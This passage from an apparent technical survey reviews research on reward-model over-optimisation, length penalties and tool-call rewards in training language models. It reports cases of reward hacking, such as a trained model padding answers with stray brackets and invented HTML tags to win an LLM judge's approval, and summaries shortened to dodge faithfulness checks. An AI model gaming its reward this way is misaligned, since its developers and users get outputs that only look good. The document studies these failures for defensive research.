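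If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the change in gold score:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α mainly sets how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly it then bends down. Under the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fails near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

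Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies were less prone to this. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater divergence. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

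The usual safeguard is to subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward, which keeps the policy near its starting point. In these experiments the penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. They expected refreshing the reward model with new comparisons during training to help more. If α and β stay constant and distances add up, k refreshes would raise the final gold score by βd log k, but they did not test this.

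### Preference data and the height of the peak

The same curve appears in methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to these methods. With GPT-4's verdicts as the true score, the formula fitted the data with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

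Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the largest possible gain is

Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that any given response is relevant to the prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM bear on the prompt. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so that is as much as the data can ever identify. Past that point, more optimisation has nothing real left to find.

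Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score rose linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, with an R² of about 0.95 to 0.99. This growth is slow, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √log M by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy. The theory also limits how much the gold score can gain but does not explain why it falls, because the ideal proxy in the proof is never wrong on average. The score can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong about some of the responses that optimisation reaches.

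### Two rewards, each with its own turning point

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended the study of over-optimisation to combined rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward term was METEOR, which measures how closely a reply's wording matches that of a reference reply. The other was 1 if a classifier assigned the reply the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise. The true score was an average of other measures of overlap with the reference and of variety in the text.

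When Moskovitz and colleagues trained on one reward term alone, the true score rose and then fell. They call the value of the term at which the fall begins its proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the true score as a function of both terms, and its peak lay away from the two separate proxy points. Training to the values at this peak also worked better than training to the separate ones. They attribute the shift to correlation between the terms, which is plausible, since raising one score also moves the other. However, they did not vary the correlation while holding the rest fixed, so the experiment shows that the safe limit for one term depends on the other, but not why.

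Their remedy replaces fixed weights with targets. The best version, ξ-PPO, keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model on condition that each reward term vᵢ equals its threshold θᵢ:

maximise −KL + Σ ξᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ)

During training, the software raises each term's weight ξᵢ while the term is below its threshold and lowers the weight once the term is above it. The weight can become negative, which pushes an excessive score back down. The thresholds were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

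This version ended with a better true score than PPO with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. Thresholds 10 per cent higher or lower did worse. When training ran three times as long, ξ-PPO also held up better than fixed weights, although one of its three runs became unstable. Another variant searched for the thresholds during a single run and, with a third reward term added, beat tuned PPO using a third of the total training steps.

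The evidence for the method is stronger than the evidence for the problem it addresses. Moskovitz and colleagues state that they chose the true score so that Goodhart's law would hold for both terms, so the experiment cannot show how often combined rewards have such turning points. Neither term is a learned model of human preference, though *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single learned reward model.

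### Whether more objectives make hacking harder

Others expect additional reward terms to protect against hacking. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue that a policy scored on several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, has to improve on all of them, which makes it harder for a poor response to score highly. They tested this with a 2-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, on prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data.

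Averaging an ordinary reward model with a separately trained attribute scorer made the gold score rise steadily under PPO, but did worse than the ordinary reward model alone under best-of-n sampling. Zhang and colleagues blame the attribute scorer, which has much less high-quality training data. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, a small attribute scorer reached 55.8 per cent and the ordinary model 64.2 per cent, where guessing would give about 50.

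They then trained both scorers as two outputs of one network. Accuracy rose to 65.4 and 71.0 per cent, and the gold score kept rising in both kinds of optimisation. But using the ordinary output alone as the reward worked about as well as using the average of the two. The attribute labels had made this single reward more accurate. The benefit cannot have come from having to satisfy several terms at once, because the policy in that case was maximising a single number.

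This makes the result compatible with Li and colleagues' proofs, which concern reward terms that a response can earn separately. Helpfulness and correctness scores measure roughly the same quality, so a response that raises one will usually raise the other, but token count has no such connection to correctness.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble applies the same idea to a single quality by using several reward models to estimate it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of merging their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. Suppose one faulty model gives a bad response 6 and the other four give it 0, while all five give a decent response 1. The bad response wins under the mean, by 1.2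 to 1. The decent response wins under the lowest score, by 1 to 0, and under the variance rule with λ = 0.5, by 1 to −1.68.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some runs reversed 25 per cent of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the lowest-score and variance rules led to no over-optimisation, but taking the mean led to some when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to stop it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

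Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more guarded conclusion using human preference labels. They pretrained five copies of a model from scratch, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time when choosing the best of 16 responses to a summarisation or dialogue prompt. Ensembles of models with different pretraining resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used, and both resisted it better than single models.

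Some hacks survived every ensemble because all the members made the same mistake. Summaries became too short when the reward was factual consistency with the source, and too long when it was general quality. Chat responses became formulaic in layout. Faithfulness rewards could also make summaries too short, even when averaged over several checkers, because a summary that makes few claims gives each checker little to mark as unsupported.

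### Penalising sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed the training step rather than the reward. They argue that hacks often occur at sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the output, such as odd formatting, changes the reward a lot. They therefore subtract a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective, to steer training towards regions where the reward changes gently. The software estimates the extra term by computing the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it, recomputing the gradient and taking the difference.

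They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One set of runs used a rule to check each answer against the key, and the other used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to judge correctness. The table gives percentage accuracy on test problems by size of the trained model.

| Method | Answer key, 0.5B | Answer key, 1.5B | Model as judge, 0.5B | Model as judge, 1.5B |
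|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without regularisation, the larger model trained on the judge's scores lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. In the smaller model's runs, the judge's scores rose sharply while the model's outputs filled with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge scored outputs wrongly even though its prompt always included the correct answer.

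The answer-key runs used a reward that combined correctness with a bonus for the right format. Without regularisation, the smaller model followed the format slightly better but got fewer answers right. Ackermann and colleagues count this as a kind of hacking, although neither term is hackable alone. The damage was mild, perhaps because an answer can follow the format without becoming less accurate, whereas shortening an answer can reduce its accuracy.

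They add that the method could favour a reward region that is flat but wrong, though they did not see this happen. A brevity bonus might create such a region, since almost any short answer earns the bonus. They did not test a length term, so the results do not show whether gradient regularisation would prevent a collapse into short wrong answers.

### Agents with an answer key

Gold-model experiments use a model in place of human judgement and measure what happens when a proxy imitates that judgement imperfectly. An agent whose answers are checked against a key needs no learned model of correctness. The fitted α and β describe errors in a learned scorer, so they cannot be used to estimate when a search agent rewarded for exact match and short answers will start to lose accuracy. A gold model also gives each reply a single quality score instead of counting right answers, tokens and searches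 separately, so it cannot show a trade-off between them like the one in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics runs.

The answer key also affects how practical each remedy is. The KL penalty, which keeps a model near its original version, is reasonable for a chatbot that already writes well, but an agent learning to search has to change a great deal. Ackermann and colleagues note that recent work with checkable rewards has generally dropped the penalty for this reason. The constraint method becomes more practical because it needs regular measurements of the true score, and held-out questions with known answers make accuracy easy to measure.

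Designers need learned reward models when an answer key can't score what they want to reward, such as the quality of a reasoning step or its support in a document. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed models that score individual reasoning steps. They found that in reinforcement learning, rewarding the outcome can work better than using step scores, which are noisier and open to severe hacking, possibly because too few people have labelled individual steps.

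## Experiments on rewarding short reasoning

A token count avoids the measurement errors of a learned reward model, but an agent can still earn reward more easily by being brief than by being correct. Most of the experiments use mathematics problems with known answers, so researchers can track both length and accuracy throughout training.

### Why developers penalise length, and how

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, often at great length. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025), a survey, gives the main reasons to shorten this working. Long reasoning uses more computing and keeps users waiting, often without improving accuracy. In most cases a model's first attempt already contains the right answer, and the later checks and alternatives contribute little. Long reasoning also slows training, because the model has to finish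 each attempt before the software can score it. A reward for correctness alone does not discourage long reasoning, since a right answer gets the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000.

Most length rewards follow one of four patterns. In the table, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is the maximum allowed, T is a target length and λ is the weight.

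| Pattern | Reward | Effect on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | c − λℓ/L | Shorter ones score higher |
| Correct-only bonus | c + λc(1 − ℓ/L) | Length makes no difference |
| Threshold penalty | c up to length T, then c − λ(ℓ − T)/T | Length counts only above T |
| Adaptive penalty | Any of these, with λ or the length scale changing during training | Depends on the pattern it adapts |

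Each pattern has variants. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the target length T at the median length of the correct answers in the group, so questions that take longer to solve get a higher target. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a correct-only method by Arora and Zanette that multiplies the reward for a correct answer by 1 − λs, where s runs from 0 to 1 depending on how the answer's length compares with that of other correct answers to the same question. An answer of average length has s = 0.5, so with λ = 0.2 it earns 0.9. *HMPO* (2026) gates the reward by multiplying an accuracy term by a brevity term. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts λ as accuracy changes during training. This cut length by more than half at comparable accuracy and avoided the collapse that a fixed penalty can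 cause.

A linear length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. If that amount is too large, shorter but less accurate answers can earn a higher average reward. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) gives a clear example, using Llama-3.2-1B, which already answered briefly, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, average length on the GSM8K school maths problems had fallen from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent. By these figures, the average combined reward rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209.

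### A sweep of penalties on wrong answers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested whether the problem comes from applying the length term to wrong answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with groups of 16 for 1,200 steps. Every run gave correct answers a bonus of 0.3 × (1 − ℓ/L), with L = 8,192 tokens. The runs differed only in β, the weight on the length of wrong answers, except for two runs with β = 0 that used different random seeds. The table gives percentage accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The untrained model scored 88.8 per cent and averaged 5,553 tokens.

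| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6 / 4,678 | 87.8 / 2,778 | 87.8 / 2,879 | 88.0 / 3,366 | 86.8 / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0 / 3,937 | 80.6 / 1,634 | 76.0 / 1,598 | 83.8 / 1,823 | 87.6 / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0 / 2,977 | 67.8 / 970 | 65.4 / 1,005 | 62.8 / 832 | 82.8 / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4 / 2,255 | 59.6 / 591 | 65.8 / 901 | 61.8 / 991 | 66.2 / 1,453 |

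All three runs with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, even when the penalty's weight was 30 times smaller than that of the bonus for correct ones. One of the two runs without the penalty also collapsed. In each case the model first shortened its reasoning with almost no loss of accuracy, then lost more than 15 points of accuracy within a few hundred steps. A developer who stopped at step 400 would have seen the shorter reasoning but not the drop in accuracy.

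These collapses differ from the Llama case because the combined reward fell too. On the MATH-500 figures, the second β = 0 run earned an average of roughly 1.05 at step 400 and 0.76 at step 1,200, compared with 0.97 before training. Reward also fell in a further run with a plain linear penalty of 0.3, from about 0.75 at step 400 to 0.66 at the end. In both runs the model would have scored higher if it had not changed after step 400, so a badly chosen penalty cannot be the whole explanation. Something in the way training turns rewards into updates must have moved the model past the point where its reward was highest.

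### The two proposed causes

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations, both based on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The first concerns wrong answers. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the gap between them accounts for most of the standard deviation, which is about 0.4 to 0.5. Each extra token lowers a wrong answer's advantage only slightly, but over thousands of updates this should gradually shorten the reasoning. In a group where every answer is wrong, a tiny length penalty has the same effect as a large one, as in the proofs.

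They also claim, mistakenly, that as the answers in an all-wrong group approach the same length, the standard deviation tends to zero and the advantages "diverge", causing explosive updates. A standardised score in a group of G cannot exceed √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for a group of 16. For the group of two in their proof, its magnitude is always 1, as their own proposition states. The proof shrinks the standard deviation while holding the difference in length fixed, but in a pair the standard deviation is always half that difference.

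The advantage per token of difference grows without limit as the lengths get closer. If two wrong answers are 1,000 and 2,000 tokens long, the shorter gets +1 and the longer −1. If they are 1,000 and 1,001 tokens long, the advantages are the same, so a difference of one token has as much effect as a difference of a thousand. The update is no larger than usual, but a trivial difference decides its direction. Many implementations, including the one in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), add a small constant to the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages towards zero when the rewards are nearly identical.

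The pressure in mixed groups also looks too weak to explain the sweep. At β = 0.01, the advantage differs by about 0.02 between the longest and shortest possible wrong answers, whereas the bonus for short correct answers changes it by up to about 0.7.

The published formulas raise a further doubt, because they disagree about how length affects the reward for a wrong answer. The analysis assumes a reward of −βℓ, so longer wrong answers score lower. But the reward that Lee and colleagues list for the sweep is −β(1 − ℓ/L), which is −β for an empty wrong answer and 0 for one at the length limit L. If the runs used that formula, longer wrong answers scored higher, and the penalty cannot have shortened them. The lengths at step 400 fit the listed formula, since the average length in the four runs that later collapsed rises steadily with β, from 2,778 tokens to 3,874. With one run per setting, that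 pattern could be chance.

The wider comparison has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues count collapses in all eight methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers, and in one of the other six. Yet as listed, two of the published methods in the first group, GRPO-LEAD and ReCut, do not favour short wrong answers. GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1, and ReCut gives −1 divided by the length, which rises as the answer gets longer. Both still collapsed, and both share with the sweep a reward for making correct answers shorter.

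That points to the second explanation, the over-compression of correct answers, which Lee and colleagues treat as a rarer accident. When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, they differ in reward only by length, so a bonus of any size favours the shortest at full strength. All-correct groups are common. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from the same untrained model, which solved 284 of the 500 problems every time and failed 25 every time. If training problems are similar, more than half the groups contain only correct answers and about one in twenty contains none. Shortening an easy solution does no harm by itself, but the habit can spread to hard problems.

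Lee and colleagues also argue that rewards with a fixed length threshold are immune to collapse, because small differences in length on either side of the threshold don't change the reward. The 200-token bonus that Li and colleagues tested is a counterexample. It rewarded wrong answers as well as right ones, and it led to collapse.

### A weight that responds to accuracy

Their remedy, ACOER, pays only correct answers and adjusts the payment during training. A correct answer of length ℓ earns

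1 + α × g(ℓ/B), where g(x) = log(1 + 5(1 − x)) / log 6

The budget B is 85 per cent of the recent average length of correct answers, but never less than 512 tokens. The weight α starts at 0.02 and grows by 2 per cent at each adjustment while accuracy holds. If accuracy falls by two points or more over 100 steps, α shrinks by 5 per cent instead. (As published, g has no value for an answer more than 2 per cent longer than the average, because the logarithm's argument is then negative, so the software presumably applies a cap.)

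The table compares the final ACOER model with the untrained model, a run rewarded for accuracy alone, and the β = 0 run that did not collapse on MATH-500. MATH-Hard contains problems similar to those in MATH-500 but harder, AIME 2025 is a 30-question American competition, and OlympiadBench has olympiad problems. Each cell gives percentage accuracy and average tokens.

| Test | Untrained | Accuracy reward only | Fixed correct-only bonus | ACOER |
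|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8 / 5,553 | 88.8 / 4,091 | 84.4 / 2,255 | 88.4 / 2,134 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4 / 7,958 | 77.6 / 6,277 | 70.9 / 4,149 | 78.1 / 3,509 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 / 13,298 | 33.3 / 11,836 | 10.0 / 8,191 | 36.7 / 8,922 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3 / 9,579 | 56.2 / 7,982 | 33.2 / 4,767 | 55.3 / 5,177 |

The fixed bonus did far more damage on other benchmarks than on MATH-500. The supposedly stable run lost 22 points on OlympiadBench and solved three AIME problems instead of nine. ACOER avoided these losses while using about half as many tokens on MATH-500 as the accuracy-only run. This is a fairer comparison than the 62 per cent saving over the untrained model, because training for accuracy alone also shortened the reasoning.

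On MATH-500, ACOER cut token use from 2,814 to 603 on the easiest problems with no loss of accuracy. On the hardest, it cut token use from 8,404 to 3,986, but accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent, a difference of a handful of problems. Lee and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of one or two points would take about 2,000 test problems, so the small gains on easier levels mean little, and the loss on the hardest level is uncertain too. Whether ACOER is reliably stable is more uncertain still, because its result comes from a single run, and a method that fails in half its runs, as the fixed bonus did, would have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in any one run.

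Lee and colleagues say that the shrinking budget prevents runaway compression, but dividing by a smaller budget increases the reward for each token saved, whereas a fixed linear bonus keeps it the same at any length. The rule that lowers α when accuracy drops is the more convincing safeguard, because it is the only one of the three mechanisms that responds to lost accuracy.

### Waiting until the model is right

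A year earlier, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, had combined a correct-only reward with a similar check on accuracy. They began from a formula Moonshot used for its Kimi models, which scores each answer from 0.5 for the shortest in the group to −0.5 for the longest. Correct answers receive this score, while wrong ones receive it only when it is negative. A short wrong answer therefore gets no bonus but still scores higher than a long wrong one. When Yuan, Xie and colleagues applied the formula from the start of training on logic puzzles, reasoning quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable. Moonshot had noted that early use can harm training and added the term only at a later stage.

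The replacement reward applies only to correct answers, and only when accuracy in the current batch is within 5 points of its best level so far. Answers within a set tolerance of the shortest correct one all get the top score, and answers beyond that score less. Suppose the tolerance is 200 tokens and the correct answers to a question run from 800 to 1,600. Every answer up to 1,000 tokens scores 0.5, one of 1,200 scores 0, and the longest scores −0.5. If all the correct answers fall within 200 tokens of each other, they score the same, so trivial differences in length don't decide the update.

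The table shows average accuracy and final length in four published training set-ups for standard training, Arora and Zanette's correct-only penalty, and the three-condition method. The first set-up uses logic puzzles and the other three use mathematics.

| Set-up | No length reward | Correct-only penalty | Three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-RL | 79 / 2,632 | 68 / 843 | 93 / 535 |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2 / 3,072 | 35.5 / 1,537 | 48.0 / 1,700 |
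| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0 / 840 | 37.8 / 655 | 42.9 / 670 |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2 / 791 | 32.2 / 532 | 43.9 / 620 |

Penalising length only in correct answers lowered accuracy in all four set-ups, by up to 12 points, so this restriction alone does not make a length reward safe. In the ablations on logic puzzles, it prevented the worst collapse, and the other two conditions, the tolerance and the accuracy check, made training steadier. Setting the tolerance to zero gave the shortest answers but lowered accuracy. Removing the accuracy check also shortened answers and could lower accuracy. Yuan, Xie and colleagues chose the settings separately for each set-up. Accuracy rose by 14 points on logic puzzles but stayed about level in mathematics.

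### Hard questions and easy ones

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, locate the problem in a penalty that ignores difficulty. Suppose each correct answer earns 1 minus γ per token and each wrong answer earns 0. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, a correct answer of length ℓ has an advantage, before division by the standard deviation, of

(1 − n/G) − γ(ℓ − (n/G) × average length of the correct answers)

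If two of eight answers are correct, both 4,000 tokens long, and γ = 0.0001, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 − 0.0001 × (4,000 − 1,000) = 0.45, compared with 0.75 without the length penalty. The baseline length is only 1,000 tokens because the formula counts wrong answers as having no length, which Peng and colleagues call a diluted baseline. This baseline is the same for every answer in the group, so it does not change which of two correct answers does better. The penalty does harm by reducing a correct answer's lead over a wrong one from 1 to 0.6, and at 10,000 tokens the lead would disappear. The effect is greatest on hard questions, because their correct solutions tend to be long.

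Their remedy compares each correct answer's length only with those of other correct answers, then multiplies the length term by n/G, the fraction of answers that are correct, so the penalty is weaker on questions the model often gets wrong. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing this scaling cut accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.5 to 21.9 per cent, while accuracy on the easier MATH-500 stayed at about 86 per cent. This is the best direct evidence that a fixed penalty is poorly suited to difficult questions, although it rests on 30 test problems, each attempted 16 times.

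Their other results do not fit the claim that a fixed penalty is too lenient on easy questions. With a linear penalty and GRPO, the same model's average length on GSM8K, the easiest test, fell from 1,683 tokens to 421, and its accuracy fell from 81.2 to 76.1 per cent. A second model went from 1,700 tokens to 224 and lost almost 10 points of accuracy. On AIME 2025, the second model lost under 4 points and the first gained slightly. Responses to the easy questions shortened the most, as one would expect if the length penalty acts at full strength in groups where every answer is correct.

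GRPO can discourage a correct answer. If a group contains six short correct answers with a reward of 1.25 each, a long correct one with 1.0 and a wrong one with 0, the mean reward is 1.06. The long correct answer then has a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely. *SmartThinker* (2026) identifies this as a flaw of any fixed weight. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) corrects it by adjusting the advantages so that correct answers always have positive ones and wrong answers never do. It also makes the length penalty stronger when more of the group is correct. On a 7-billion-parameter model, average length on four tests fell by 39 per cent, and average accuracy was close to that of plain GRPO (71.1 against 71.3 per cent). But accuracy was again lower on difficult problems, by between 2 and 3 points on the two hardest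 tests.

All these methods assume that harder questions benefit from more reasoning. He and colleagues found that length mattered mainly for questions that the model solves between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. On those, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and fell for much shorter or longer ones. On questions the model almost always failed, extra length hardly helped. Their method, CARE, therefore splits each group of responses into a shorter and a longer half, and rewards responses for being shorter or longer depending on which half was more accurate. If the halves are equally accurate, as when every response is correct or every response is wrong, CARE doesn't reward either. With Qwen3-4B, CARE averaged 57.4 per cent across four tests with 6,907 tokens, compared with 54.8 per cent and 7,767 tokens for GRPO rewarded for accuracy alone.

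Other researchers change which parts of an answer the penalty affects. *Step-GRPO* (2026) penalises an answer only for being redundant relative to the other answers in its group. This cut reasoning from about 9,000 tokens to 4,000 and kept accuracy at about 0.82, while a fixed token penalty lowered accuracy to 0.74. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) exempts tokens the model is uncertain about if they come early enough in the answer. It reports reductions in length of up to 52.9 per cent, with average accuracy the same or better.

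### Reasoning that shrinks without a length reward

Reasoning can also become much shorter when brevity is not rewarded. Liu, Lu and colleagues, at Meta, trained models to decide whether a post violates a content policy. The reward depended on the final yes-or-no label, and rewarded neither short answers nor the reasoning itself. During training, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the model wrote a brief or empty explanation before the label. A yes-or-no label is easier to get right without reasoning than the answer to a mathematics problem, so the reasoning may have raised the reward too little for training to preserve it.

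Liu, Lu and colleagues responded by adding a reward for keeping the reasoning within a target length range, and another in which a judge model scores the reasoning against the policy. They measured F1 on flagged posts rather than on words. With one 7-billion-parameter model, F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.54 with the length reward and to 0.60 with both rewards. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the length reward made no difference and the judge raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61. The uncertainty ranges are wide and several overlap, but the second result suggests that rewarding what a model writes is more useful than making it write more.

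*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) also found that reasoning shrank to almost nothing when a model was trained to reason about audio with plain GRPO. The paper's full reward also scored the quality of the reasoning, and without its length penalty, answers grew without limit. A length penalty can therefore be needed to stop another auxiliary reward term from making answers too long.

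Shorter reasoning also distorts measures of its quality. In the moderation experiments, the measured rate of factual errors fell as the explanations shrank, through the same loophole that made Eisenstein and colleagues' summaries too short. Liu, Lu and colleagues judge that the model did not use the evidence any better. By contrast, a LessWrong post, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, reports a gain in faithfulness that persisted after controlling for length. Faithfulness here means that a model given a hint mentions using it in its written reasoning, which is narrower than dependence on retrieved evidence. Length penalties on two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, made these mentions more common, roughly in proportion to the tokens saved, but also made the models more likely to take shortcuts.

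### Model size and other kinds of task

A length reward fails differently depending on the size of the model. He and colleagues applied the same linear length penalty, with a weight of 1, to three sizes of Qwen3. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, length collapsed after about 35 steps and accuracy dropped. In the 4-billion model, length fell and then rose again, because wrong answers stayed long while correct ones kept shrinking, and more responses ended without a usable answer. The 8-billion model remained mostly stable. Lee and colleagues' sweep used only the smallest of these sizes, so its collapse rates probably overstate the risk for larger models. None of these experiments used models near the size of the leading commercial ones.

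Most of the results also come from one or two runs per setting, on mathematics or logic, where a program can check every answer. The correct-only methods depend on that check. If it accepts some wrong answers, or an agent learns to exploit it, the brevity bonus goes to short answers that only look correct. Yuan, Xie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters more for search agents, because a correct-only bonus would favour one that skipped the search and answered from memory.

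## Experiments on charging or paying for tool calls

Tool calls are the other large cost that developers try to cut. The result of each call stays in the text the model reads, so one useless search makes every later turn more expensive. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that call for several tools. They judged that 68 per cent of the tool calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

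The right number of tool calls varies from question to question. Penalising each call can teach an agent to stop using its tools, and rewarding each call can teach it to use them needlessly.

### Three rewards for the same agent

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, produced both failures by changing the reward and keeping the starting model, data and training settings the same. Their agent works on jobs that consist of n smaller tasks, each with a known answer that one of its tools can return. If the agent solves m of the tasks with c tool calls, it gets two scores:

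- Recall, r = m/n, is the share of the required tasks that it solved.
- Precision, p = m/c, is the number of tasks it solved per call. (A tiny constant added to c prevents division by zero.)

One run used recall as the reward, another used precision, and a third used their harmonic mean, F1 = 2pr/(p + r), which simplifies to 2m/(n + c). The table gives each reward's score for four attempts at a job with four tasks.

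| Attempt | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call, 1 task solved | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 4 calls, 2 tasks solved | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 calls, 4 tasks solved | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 20 calls, 4 tasks solved | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Recall is the same for the last two attempts because wasted calls don't lower it. Precision is highest for the first attempt, which stopped after one success. If another call has probability q of solving one more task, it raises expected recall whenever q is above zero, expected precision only if q is above m/c, and expected F1 only if q is above m/(n + c), which is half the current F1. After one call and one success, precision is already at its maximum, so further calls can't raise it, but the next call raises expected F1 if its chance of success is better than one in five.

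Training went as these rules suggest. Rewarding recall alone made the number of turns per attempt grow so fast that the sequences became too long and training collapsed. Rewarding precision alone made the number of turns drop sharply, which left the agent too cautious for multi-step tasks, and training later collapsed too. With F1, both the number of turns and the training stayed stable. The 14-billion-parameter model trained with F1 scored 58.1 per cent on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, up from 48.5 per cent before reinforcement learning. It took about as many steps per task as before (3.2 against 3.1), so the reward prevented both extremes but did not reduce the number of calls.

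Tian and colleagues describe only one run for each reward, and precision alone is an unusual reward because it gives no credit for finishing the job. Using the harmonic mean may matter more than the balance between recall and precision. A plain average of the two, which Tian and colleagues did not test, would give the first attempt in the table 0.63 and the second 0.50, so it would favour stopping after one easy success. F1 also has a weakness, because it scores the first attempt above the last one, which finished the whole job.

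### Charges that teach an agent to avoid its tools

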